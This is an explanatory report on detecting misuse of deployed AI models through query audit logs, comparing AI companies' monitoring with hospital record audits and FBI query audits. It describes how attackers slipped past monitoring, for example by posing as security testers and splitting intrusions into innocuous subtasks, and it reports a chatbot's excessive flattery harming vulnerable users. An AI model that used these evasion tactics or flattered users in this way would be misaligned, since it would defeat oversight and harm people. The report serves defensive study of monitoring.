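# Using query audit logs to detect misuse of deployed AI systems

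## What a query audit log records and what later review can do

A query audit log records the content of each request to a computer system, the account that made it, the time, and the response or action that followed. Hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies have long kept such logs, mainly to monitor authorized users. Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now keep them too. Some of the many people who use these models want help with fraud, malicious software or weapons. Automatic filters stop some of this misuse before the model answers, and reviewing the logs afterward can find some of the rest.

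The idea of using audit records to detect misuse is much older than deployed AI models. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980), a study of how to improve one customer's audit records, argued that as access controls improved, those records would become almost the only way to detect use that is "authorized but excessive". Much AI misuse fits that description, because a person who asks a model for a fraudulent message usually holds a valid account and uses it in the ordinary way.

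### One entry, field by field

Here is an invented entry. A fictional company, Larkfield Messaging, has built an app on top of an AI model, and a user has sent a request through the app.

| Field | Invented value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 7f31-0092 | Lets an investigator retrieve this one request |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 02:14:09 UTC | Places the request in a sequence |
| Organisation | Larkfield Messaging | Names the customer that holds the contract |
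| Credential | Key ending 88Q | Identifies the password-like string that Larkfield's software sent |
| End-user code | u-5c9e | Stands for one of Larkfield's own users |
| Network address and software | 198.51.100.7, a script | Helps link accounts that share equipment |
| Request | Forty text messages posing as a bank's fraud team, each asking for a passcode | Holds the content a reviewer has to judge |
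| Response | All forty messages | Establishes what help the user received |
| Tool calls | Opened a file of forty phone numbers | Records what the model did besides writing |
| Classifier score | Fraud, 0.81 | Ranks the request for review |
| Action | Answered, then flagged | Records what the company did |

A flag marks a query, conversation or account for closer review. A rule, a person or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can add one.

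Most of these fields are decades old. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a 1995 handbook from the US standards agency, recommends recording the time of an event, the user's ID, the program or command that started it, and the result. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which restates a NIST rule on audit records, adds the place and source of the event. Content matters far more in an AI log than in these older logs, because the "command" is nearly always a request to answer a prompt. NIST made a related point about ordinary computers, that knowing someone tried to delete a log file is much more useful than knowing only that they issued a delete command.

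Some audit logs leave out the content of chats. The audit log that Anthropic's enterprise customers can export lists an identifier for each chat but not its title or text, which customers have to export separately. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs, by contrast, may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Agents, which are models that carry out long chains of actions, need more extensive logging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log each tool an agent uses, the parameters it passes and the outcome, along with reasoning traces that include the plans it rejected.

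Even a full entry can leave attribution uncertain, which means tying a logged query to the person or organisation that made it. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a US government manual, requires enough detail to trace an event to a specific individual or process. The Larkfield entry can be traced firmly to Larkfield but only weakly to a person, because someone may have stolen the key or several people may share the account behind u-5c9e. The entry includes that code only because Larkfield chose to send it. OpenAI, for example, recommends such identifiers to its business customers but doesn't require them. Some entries can also mislead. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that automated processes can appear in its activity log under a user's name, and that a "viewed" event means an app loaded a chat, whether or not anyone looked at it.

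It is also unclear whether the request was misuse at all. Larkfield's user may be a criminal, or may work for a firm that sends fake scam messages to a client's staff, with the client's consent, to train them. Either could run a script at two in the morning with a list of phone numbers.

### Before the answer, soon after it, and months later

A company can act on the Larkfield request at three times. It can block the request as it arrives. For example, OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs extra checks, and the user receives nothing if a check fails. Of the three, only blocking prevents the answer, but the company has to decide quickly, based on what the user has typed so far.

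Review hours or days later is too late to stop that answer, but it can draw on more evidence. A reviewer can see that u-5c9e made similar requests on nine consecutive nights, each for a different bank. NIST described this kind of review as a batch job, run perhaps daily, and judged that people could almost never read a large system's records in real time because there were too many.

A search of old logs starts with a report from outside the company. Suppose a bank complains in January about messages its customers received in October, and an investigator searches the logs for the wording or the phone numbers. Success depends on the retention period, which is how long a company keeps a log before deleting it. OpenAI by default keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for preventing harm, so the October entry would probably be gone unless somebody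 had already acted on the flag. The company must also have been recording at the time. The activity log that Anthropic offers its business customers goes back six years at most, and it starts recording only when the customer switches it on.

### Discovery, reconstruction and deterrence

An audit log can help a company discover unreported misuse, reconstruct misuse it already knows about, or deter people from misuse. People who disagree about whether audit logs work often have different purposes in mind.

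Discovery is the hardest of these, because the reviewer begins without a name or a date. The traditional method is to look for unusual behaviour. NIST gives the example of a personnel clerk who prints far more records than the average user and may be selling them. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Denning generalised this into the hypothesis that abnormal patterns in a system's audit records can reveal security violations. James P. Anderson Co. conceded in 1980 that small amounts of misuse by an authorised user, such as an employee extracting two extra records, would escape detection under any circumstances. This should worry an AI company, since a single answer may be all that a user needs. But the records available in 1980 held little beyond times, volumes and file names. A reviewer who has the text of a request can sometimes recognise misuse from one query, even if the account otherwise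 looks normal.

Reconstruction requires less of the log, because a victim, a journalist or the police supply the lead and the investigator needs only complete, searchable records. The benefit can be large, since one confirmed case may lead to other accounts that share a network address or payment card.

A log can in principle deter misuse even if nobody reads it. A NIST handbook states that users are less likely to try to get around a security policy if they know that a log records their actions. The claim is plausible, but the handbook gives no measurements to support it. The effect also seems to depend on what a user stands to lose. A nurse could lose a job and a licence, while someone using a free account and a throwaway email address risks little more than the account.

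### The basic rates

Of the log's uses, only discovering misuse requires arithmetic. Suppose people make 1,250 queries to a model and the company can review 1,000 of them. All the counts here are invented, and the share of misuse in this example is probably far higher than in real traffic.

| | Flagged | Logged, not flagged | Not open to review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
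| Legitimate use | 14 | 976 | 245 | 1,235 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 250 | 1,250 |

Coverage is the share of all queries that appear in the log and are open to review. Here it is 1,000 of 1,250, or 80%. Coverage can be below 100% even when the software works correctly. For example, OpenAI lets approved business customers keep their text out of its abuse monitoring logs.

The base rate is the share of all queries that are misuse, 15 of 1,250, or 1.2%. The detection rate is the share of misuse queries that are flagged, 6 of 15, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate queries that are flagged, 14 of 1,235, or about 1.1%. Precision is the share of flags that are misuse, 6 of 20, or 30%. The last two are easy to confuse. The system wrongly flags about one legitimate query in ninety, but most of its flags are wrong because legitimate queries are so much more common than misuse.

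The company can't see this whole table. Its reviewers read the 20 flagged queries and, if they judge them well, learn the precision. The four unflagged cases of misuse look like the other 976 unflagged entries, and the five outside the log can't be reviewed at all. To estimate a detection rate, the company would have to read a random sample of unflagged queries, or plant test cases and count how many it catches. Either method would cover only logged misuse, where the rate is 6 of 10, or 60%. Readers therefore can't learn much from a published precision figure about how much misuse a company misses.

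All of these rates also depend on the unit. A base rate can be measured per query, conversation or account, and one determined user who sends 500 requests counts as 500 cases when the unit is the query but as one case when it is the account.

### Two older systems

Hospitals have faced a similar problem since they moved patient records onto computers. Clinicians need wide access, because a nurse on a night shift may have to open the record of an unexpected patient, and locking records too tightly would endanger people. So hospitals commonly grant broad access, log each opening of a record, and later check the logs for staff who snooped on a neighbour, colleague, former partner or celebrity. As with an AI service, the users have authorised access, the logs are too large for anyone to read in full, and abuse makes up a small part of them.

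The second system is the US government's, and it covers FBI searches of communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Enacted in 2008, Section 702 allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their conversations with Americans. The FBI receives part of this data, and its staff search it. A U.S. person query is an FBI search of this data with a term likely to identify an American citizen, permanent resident or US organisation. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), every search must be intended to retrieve foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to that purpose, and be based on specific facts that make a result likely. The U.S. Code also requires a record of each U.S. person query term.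 In 2018 the court that oversees the programme held that the FBI's procedures did not meet this requirement, as Lawfare reported, and from 2019 the FBI made its staff write down a justification for each U.S. person query.

The FBI case is valuable because the checking is so thorough. A 2024 law requires the Department of Justice (DOJ) to audit every U.S. person query by the FBI within 180 days, according to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a booklet from the US intelligence agencies. This is feasible because there are relatively few queries. *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (Associated Press, 2025) gives 57,094 for 2023 and 5,518 for 2024, and *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) gives 7,413 for 2025. Lawyers can read that many entries, but nobody could do the same for a popular chatbot.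 The audits yield a compliance rate, the share of reviewed queries that the auditor judged to follow the rules, which is a different quantity from any in the table above. The programme's legal authority lapsed in June 2026, perhaps only temporarily, according to Masnick and Cushing's *backdoor searches*, but the published audits are from earlier years.

Both comparisons make misuse of AI systems look easier to detect than it is, mostly because of who the users are. Nurses and FBI analysts are insiders, meaning people with authorised access to a system or its logs. Their employer has checked their identity, trained them and issued a login, and it can call them in to explain a search. It also knows something about their work, such as which ward a nurse was on. An AI company's customers are mostly members of the public who give no reason for a request, and a person whom the company bans can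 open a new account. OpenAI asks the businesses that build on its models to guard against this. AI companies also have insiders, namely the employees who can read customers' conversations. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a separate log, available to some business customers, of when its staff viewed their content.

When a clerk snoops on a patient, the look-up is itself the wrongful act, so the log records it. An AI company's log records only the preparation if someone uses a model to write forty fraudulent messages, because the fraud happens later, on other people's phones. The company has to infer the rest.

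### Five premises

The case for relying on audit logs to catch misuse can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. Misuse leaves a record.
2. Someone can tie the record to a person.
3. Reviewers can tell misuse from legitimate use.
4. Reviewers can handle the number of flags.
5. Someone acts on the findings in time to matter.

Each is an empirical claim that can be tested against the experience of hospitals, the FBI and AI companies. James P. Anderson Co. had already identified the types of user for whom the first three would fail. A "clandestine user" controls the machine well enough to keep actions out of the record. The closest AI equivalent may be someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, where no company keeps a log. A "masquerader" works under another person's login, so the record identifies the wrong person. A "legitimate user" misuses their own access, and their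 records may look entirely normal. On flags and timely action, NIST warned that even the best audit trail is of limited value if nobody reviews it promptly.

Reconstruction can do without the fourth premise, because a complaint replaces the flags, and deterrence mainly requires users to believe the premises. Discovery needs all five to hold at once. If, for illustration, each premise held in four out of five cases of misuse and the failures were independent, review would lead to timely action in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a person who hides behind a false account will probably disguise the requests too. That would push the share above a third, but the people caught would disproportionately be the careless ones.

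## How AI companies log and review the use of their models

AI companies review logged conversations in stages, starting with automatic checks, which need few resources, and ending with human investigators, who can read only a small part of the traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an outline of their process. The invented Larkfield request, for forty text messages posing as a bank's fraud team, would go through such a process roughly as follows.

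### Storage and the first flag

The company first stores an entry like Larkfield's. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends also logging the documents a model retrieved, any approvals by the user and the model version. In the Larkfield case, the record of tool use may matter most, because opening a file of phone numbers suggests that somebody meant to send the messages. In their public accounts of monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully list what they keep or what their monitoring covers.

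Classifiers score the request while the model is answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude, the company's model, that staff have prompted or trained to detect particular violations. Several can run on one conversation at once. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images.

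When a score is high, Anthropic may immediately add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans people only for egregious behaviour. Larkfield's user received all forty messages and a flag, so the case moves to later review.

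### Finding harms that nobody listed

A classifier scores each conversation for a harm that someone has already defined. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain why this wasn't enough when Anthropic let Claude operate computers in October 2024. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers.

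The method has two levels. First, a model compresses each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records the user's intent and any real-world outcome. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative exchanges so that a person can check them. Larkfield's user's nine nights of requests about nine different banks would become visible at this second level.

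The model has a description of known harms and instructions to also flag overtly harmful use that the description doesn't cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't in the description. This one example is good evidence that open-ended review can find something new, but it doesn't show how often the method fails. Anthropic's staff also compared summaries with the original exchanges, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough for their purpose. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and detection rate of the account-level flags against human judgment, but they didn't publish the results.

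Anthropic's other tool, Clio, looks for patterns across many users. As *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describe it, the process works like this:

1. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software converts one feature, such as the topic, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into clusters.
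3. A model writes a summary of each cluster, and the software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to a specific kind of writing.
4. Another model scores each summary for privacy, from 1 for direct identifiers such as names to 5 for general details only.

Clustering similar requests can help an analyst find a harm without naming it in advance. If three hundred accounts asked for fake bank messages, their requests could form a cluster, and the analyst would only have to recognise what it was. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reported that Anthropic could use Clio to spot new malicious users and had used it to monitor queries about elections.

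To protect privacy, Clio removes clusters with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or with few users. If Anthropic applies the same cut-off in its safety work, Clio would miss one person making a rare and dangerous request. Summarising account by account covers part of this gap, since it doesn't depend on other people making similar requests. In August 2025 Anthropic listed both tools among its methods for monitoring harmful use.

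Later research has concentrated on privacy. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such a system's insights, while *CALLIOPE* (2026) is about producing privacy-preserving insights without embeddings. In one of *CALLIOPE*'s tests, a language model has to pick out the one conversation summary that comes from a different cluster than the others. Success would show that the clusters are coherent, but coherent clusters could still leave a new type of fraud scattered among ordinary requests for marketing copy.

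Some harms cannot be seen in any single conversation, even if a model summarises it well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

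### Investigation, bans and referrals

People review flags that seem serious. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a more detailed review. In Anthropic's monitoring of computer use, a reviewer who found an account summary worrying read the exchanges it cited and then a random sample of the rest. The sample is a sensible precaution because a summary that cites only the worst exchanges could make a normal account look sinister. A reviewer of Larkfield's user might find a client's written consent to a staff training exercise.

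Investigators also look for misuse that no classifier has flagged. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which studies the most severe cases, looks for unusual spikes in account activity and watches hacker forums and social media. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, some leads also come from partners and public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. That investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The case shows that OpenAI's records helped reconstruct the group's activity, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have found the group without the lead.

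Published cases don't always explain how the investigation began. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably in China, used to write social media posts for covert political campaigns. It doesn't explain how OpenAI first noticed them or how long that took. It does show that the content of a log can reveal a campaign's plans. Users in one group asked ChatGPT to polish their own work reports, which set out the campaign's objectives and its methods for avoiding detection on Facebook.

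A blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to host the proposed research, which would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but investigators kept looking and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days. In a separate search of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

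The usual outcomes are a warning or a ban, which the user can appeal. OpenAI also tries to find and ban the same person's other accounts. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. In describing this process, neither company says how many flags people read, what share they dismiss or how long a flag waits for review. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether reviewers keep up with the flags or act in time.

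### An espionage campaign disguised as security testing

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

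The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so reviewing single requests could reveal little. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't name the rule or tool that detected it. The logs also contained thousands of requests, at a peak rate of several operations per second, far too fast for a person typing.

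Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude had searched stolen data for valuable material, and the evidence suggested that the group had already given other teams lasting access. Banning accounts doesn't remove that access, so Anthropic's warnings to affected organisations were probably at least as important as the bans.

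Counting hacking techniques wouldn't have singled this group out either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to compare 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk. It still received the highest possible risk score because it had linked the techniques into one largely automated operation, which a reviewer could see only by looking at the whole sequence.

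### Networks of accounts that copied Claude

The second set of cases involves distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three had responded publicly.

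A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which is harmless on its own. The networks stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic identified the companies using network addresses and other request metadata (data about a request rather than its text), which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

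Detection seems to have come late, at least by volume. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but that campaign was the largest of the three, with over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic gives no start dates for the campaigns. A ban can only stop further copying, because Anthropic can't take back answers that a competitor has already saved.

In September 2026 Anthropic described further copying campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including the three it had named in February. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it had reported in February for all three companies. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some of this increase may reflect better detection, but the February bans seem unlikely to have deterred much.

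The later cases also show that the account named in a log may not identify the person who wrote the query. Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi model. An entry in Anthropic's log would list a fraudulent account, although the query came through Moonshot from a customer who didn't know that Anthropic would receive it.

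### Review finds what it looks for

A company can hold evidence of harm in its logs for months without searching for it. For the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2025 ChatGPT had begun to flatter users excessively, and some people with delusions or suicidal thoughts came to harm. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when users sent strange emails to chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders.

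After August 2025, OpenAI staff analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. The company also began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Distress is not misuse, but a company could miss a new kind of fraud in the same way until it looked for it, because even with a random sample, someone has to decide what to look for.

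Anthropic's reports of child abuse material show a similar effect on a smaller scale. In the first half of 2025, it described using only hash matching, which can recognise an image only if it is already in a database. It later added a classifier to detect new images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US centre that collects them. The classifier produced 2,018 of these, and hash matching produced 12,614 (84%). The high share from hash matching may mean that most such material is already known, or that known material is much easier to detect.

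### What counts of catches can't show

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. The percentages in the last column are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
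| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

None of these numbers is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many accounts broke the rules. Even if every ban in early 2026 was correct, the same published count could mean that Anthropic caught 95% of the accounts that broke the rules, if there were 12 million of them, or 10%, if there were 114 million.

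Changes over time are almost as hard to interpret. Anthropic's count of banned accounts fell from 1.1 million in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in early 2025, and then rose steeply. The 2026 increase could come from more users, better detection or networks that open thousands of throwaway accounts. It could also come from less careful bans, which would fit the higher share of successful appeals. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, and the total includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country. Many of those users may never have asked for anything harmful.

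Counts of investigated cases have the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but OpenAI's page on content moderation gives no total for banned accounts. Guru and colleagues studied only the 832 accounts with enough detail to classify. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. The increase may reflect more dangerous users, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

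### What the law requires

Companies do most of this logging by choice. The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. A general chatbot is not covered unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must document and report serious incidents, a much narrower duty than keeping every query.

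A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires reports on content moderation but doesn't require companies to store conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's automatic detection and its system for user complaints. In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, but neither requires them to log what users ask.

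US federal law is stricter about child abuse material. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, explains that online services must report such material if they find it but have no duty to search for it. Courts have upheld the law partly for that reason, because a search compelled by the government might count as a government search, which the US Constitution restricts. De Mello Barreto also points out that a company required to report whatever it finds may decide not to look, a drawback that would apply to any similar rule for AI misuse.

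## Telling snooping from legitimate access in hospital records

Hospitals in the United States, unlike AI companies, must by law log the use of their systems and review the logs. The Security Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health privacy law, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system holding electronic patient information. Vida's *EHR Audit Trail*, a guide to the rule, says hospitals must keep these records for at least six years, compared with OpenAI's default of up to 30 days. But the rule doesn't specify how to tell snooping from legitimate access. Researchers have tried several methods, some on real hospital logs.

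### Why hospitals check afterwards

Restricting hospital employees to the records of patients assigned to them rarely works, partly because medical students and residents may change departments as often as once a week, so the permissions would constantly be out of date (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011, *Explanation-Based Auditing*). Mistaken refusals can also endanger patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, by Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, describes "break-the-glass" access, which lets clinicians authorise themselves in an emergency on the understanding that somebody will review the access later.

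*To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) describes the usual routine, in which an employee searches for a patient by name and date of birth, picks the right person from a list and opens the record. Software raises alerts about suspicious accesses as they happen, but auditors examine only some of the alerts, at the end of each audit cycle.

Security officers can't review every access to hospital records. The University of Michigan Health System logged over 4 million accesses in one week of Fabbri and LeFevre's study. The four main fields in each entry were the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. None of these gave the reason for the access. Menon, Jiang and colleagues report in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (2013) that security officers can generally analyse no more than a few hundred cases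 per review period, because each one takes so long. Four hundred cases would be about one in 10,000 of a week's accesses at Michigan.

### Fixed rules

The simplest way to choose those few hundred cases is to look for a personal connection between the employee and the patient. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines staff records with the access log to find employees who opened the records of co-workers, family members, neighbours or VIPs.

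*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which used 48.6 million accesses from Vanderbilt's medical centre, shows how little information such rules need. They flag an access if the employee and the patient:

- have the same surname,
- work in the same department,
- live at the same address, or
- live within a set distance of each other.

One access can match several rules. A man who opens his wife's record may match on both surname and address, so the researchers treated each combination of rules as a separate type of alert. This is sensible because two people who share a surname and an address are much more likely to be related than two who share only a surname. The researchers also removed repeat accesses by the same employee to the same record on the same day, which made up 79.5% of the log.

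A rule like this detects a relationship, and the hospital must then find out whether that relationship was the reason for the access. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tested how informative such flags are by comparing how often they occurred with how often they should occur in theory, using 8 million accesses from one week in a large system.

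A simple version of that calculation works as follows. Suppose that 1% of staff and 1% of patients are called Smith. If staff opened records at random, both people would be called Smith in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of accesses, or one in 10,000. Adding up the same product for every surname gives the rate expected by chance:

expected rate = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …

Here s is the share of staff with a given surname and p is the share of patients with it.

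The study found that specific flags occurred more often than expected. Snooping could cause this, but so could ordinary care. Hospital employees and their families often live nearby and may be treated at the same hospital, where colleagues have to open their records. The study therefore looked for clinical reasons behind the flagged accesses, and five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of them. A hospital could discard those flags before anyone read them. The study treats these figures as the minimum that clinical reasons can explain, so the remaining flags are not all misuse.

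Fixed rules also miss snooping when staff records show no connection between the employee and the patient. A hospital's personnel files don't list employees' former partners, and an employee may look up a stranger from the news.

### Looking for a reason to clear an access

Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for a legitimate reason for each access, rather than for signs of snooping, and leaves only the accesses for which it finds none. They hypothesize that every proper access has a reason, and that the hospital's database usually contains it, because hospitals already record appointments, prescriptions and test orders.

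The first two entries below come from their paper. The third is invented.

| User | Patient | Related information in the database | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Dave | Alice | Alice has an appointment with Dr. Dave | Explained |
| Dr. Dave | Bob | Bob has an appointment with Dr. Mike, who works in Pediatrics with Dr. Dave | Explained through a colleague |
| Dr. Dave | Carol | Carol has an appointment with a surgeon in another department | Not explained |

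For Alice, the software takes the patient from the log entry, finds her row in the appointments table, and checks whether the doctor named there is the person who opened the record. For Bob, it also has to use a table of staff departments to connect Dr. Mike to Dr. Dave. Carol's appointment would explain why somebody opened her record, but not why Dr. Dave did.

Fabbri and LeFevre call each such path an explanation template. It is a database query that doesn't name any particular patient or doctor, so one template can explain thousands of accesses. An administrator can write templates by hand, or software can search for paths that explain many accesses and propose them for approval.

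The researchers tested the method on about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. A few handwritten templates explained 90% of accesses. That figure overstates how well the method works, because most accesses were repeats, and one template counted an access as explained if the same person had opened the same record before. That template would also explain every look a snooper took at a record after the first. When the researchers considered only first accesses, the templates for appointments, visits and documents explained about 11% of them, partly because an appointment record usually lists the doctor but not the nurses who work with that doctor.

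To fill this gap, the researchers used the log itself to group employees who tended to open the same patients' records. One group clearly corresponded to the cancer centre. Another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students on rotation there, a link that department codes would not have shown. With these groups, the method explained over 94% of all accesses.

The researchers then had software find templates in six days of data and tested them on first accesses from the seventh day. A template's length is the number of links in its path.

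| Length | Typical explanation | First accesses explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The patient had an appointment with this employee | 34% |
| 3 | A combination of two types of event, such as an appointment and a medication order | 51% |
| 4 | An event involved another member of this employee's group | 73% |

Longer paths explain more accesses, but they are also more likely to clear improper ones. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre made a fake log of the same size by pairing employees and patients at random, and counted how many fake accesses the templates explained. With fairly broad groups, about 93% of the explained accesses were real. When they added lab, medication and radiology records, which offer many more paths, the share fell to 66%. They call this share precision, but they calculate it from cleared accesses, not flagged ones.

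Random pairs are also too easy a test. Only about 0.03% of all possible pairs of employee and patient appeared in the real log, so a random pair will rarely look like normal work. A real snooper is more likely to choose a neighbour, a colleague or an interesting patient down the corridor. If a nurse snoops on a patient the nurse's own team is treating, a group template will probably mark the access as legitimate. The method therefore seems weakest for the patients who are easiest to snoop on, and the fake log can't measure that weakness.

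Most unexplained accesses are probably innocent too. They make up six per cent of 4.5 million accesses a week, or 270,000. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who place intravenous lines for patients all over the hospital. The researchers' data didn't record why each of these nurses treated a patient. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) presents a later commercial version of the method and claims that it filters out 95–99% of accesses. At Michigan's volume, that would still leave 45,000 to 225,000 a week, so a hospital would have to rank them and read only the top of the list.

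Explanation-based auditing works better after a delay. Fabbri told Healthcare IT News, in *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, that a doctor may see a patient but not write a note until 24 hours later. A system that checked for a reason immediately would find none, but a review two days later would find the note.

Patients can also help review accesses to their records. A patient would recognise the name of a former partner, whom hospital rules are unlikely to flag. Fabbri and LeFevre designed their explanations mainly for patients who want to know who has opened their records but may not recognise the radiologist who read their x-ray. Duffy (2013), in *Facilitating Patient and Administrator Analyses of Electronic Health Record Accesses*, built an interface that shows explanations to both patients and administrators, and tested it on a log from Northwestern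 Memorial Hospital in Chicago.

### Detecting unusual accesses

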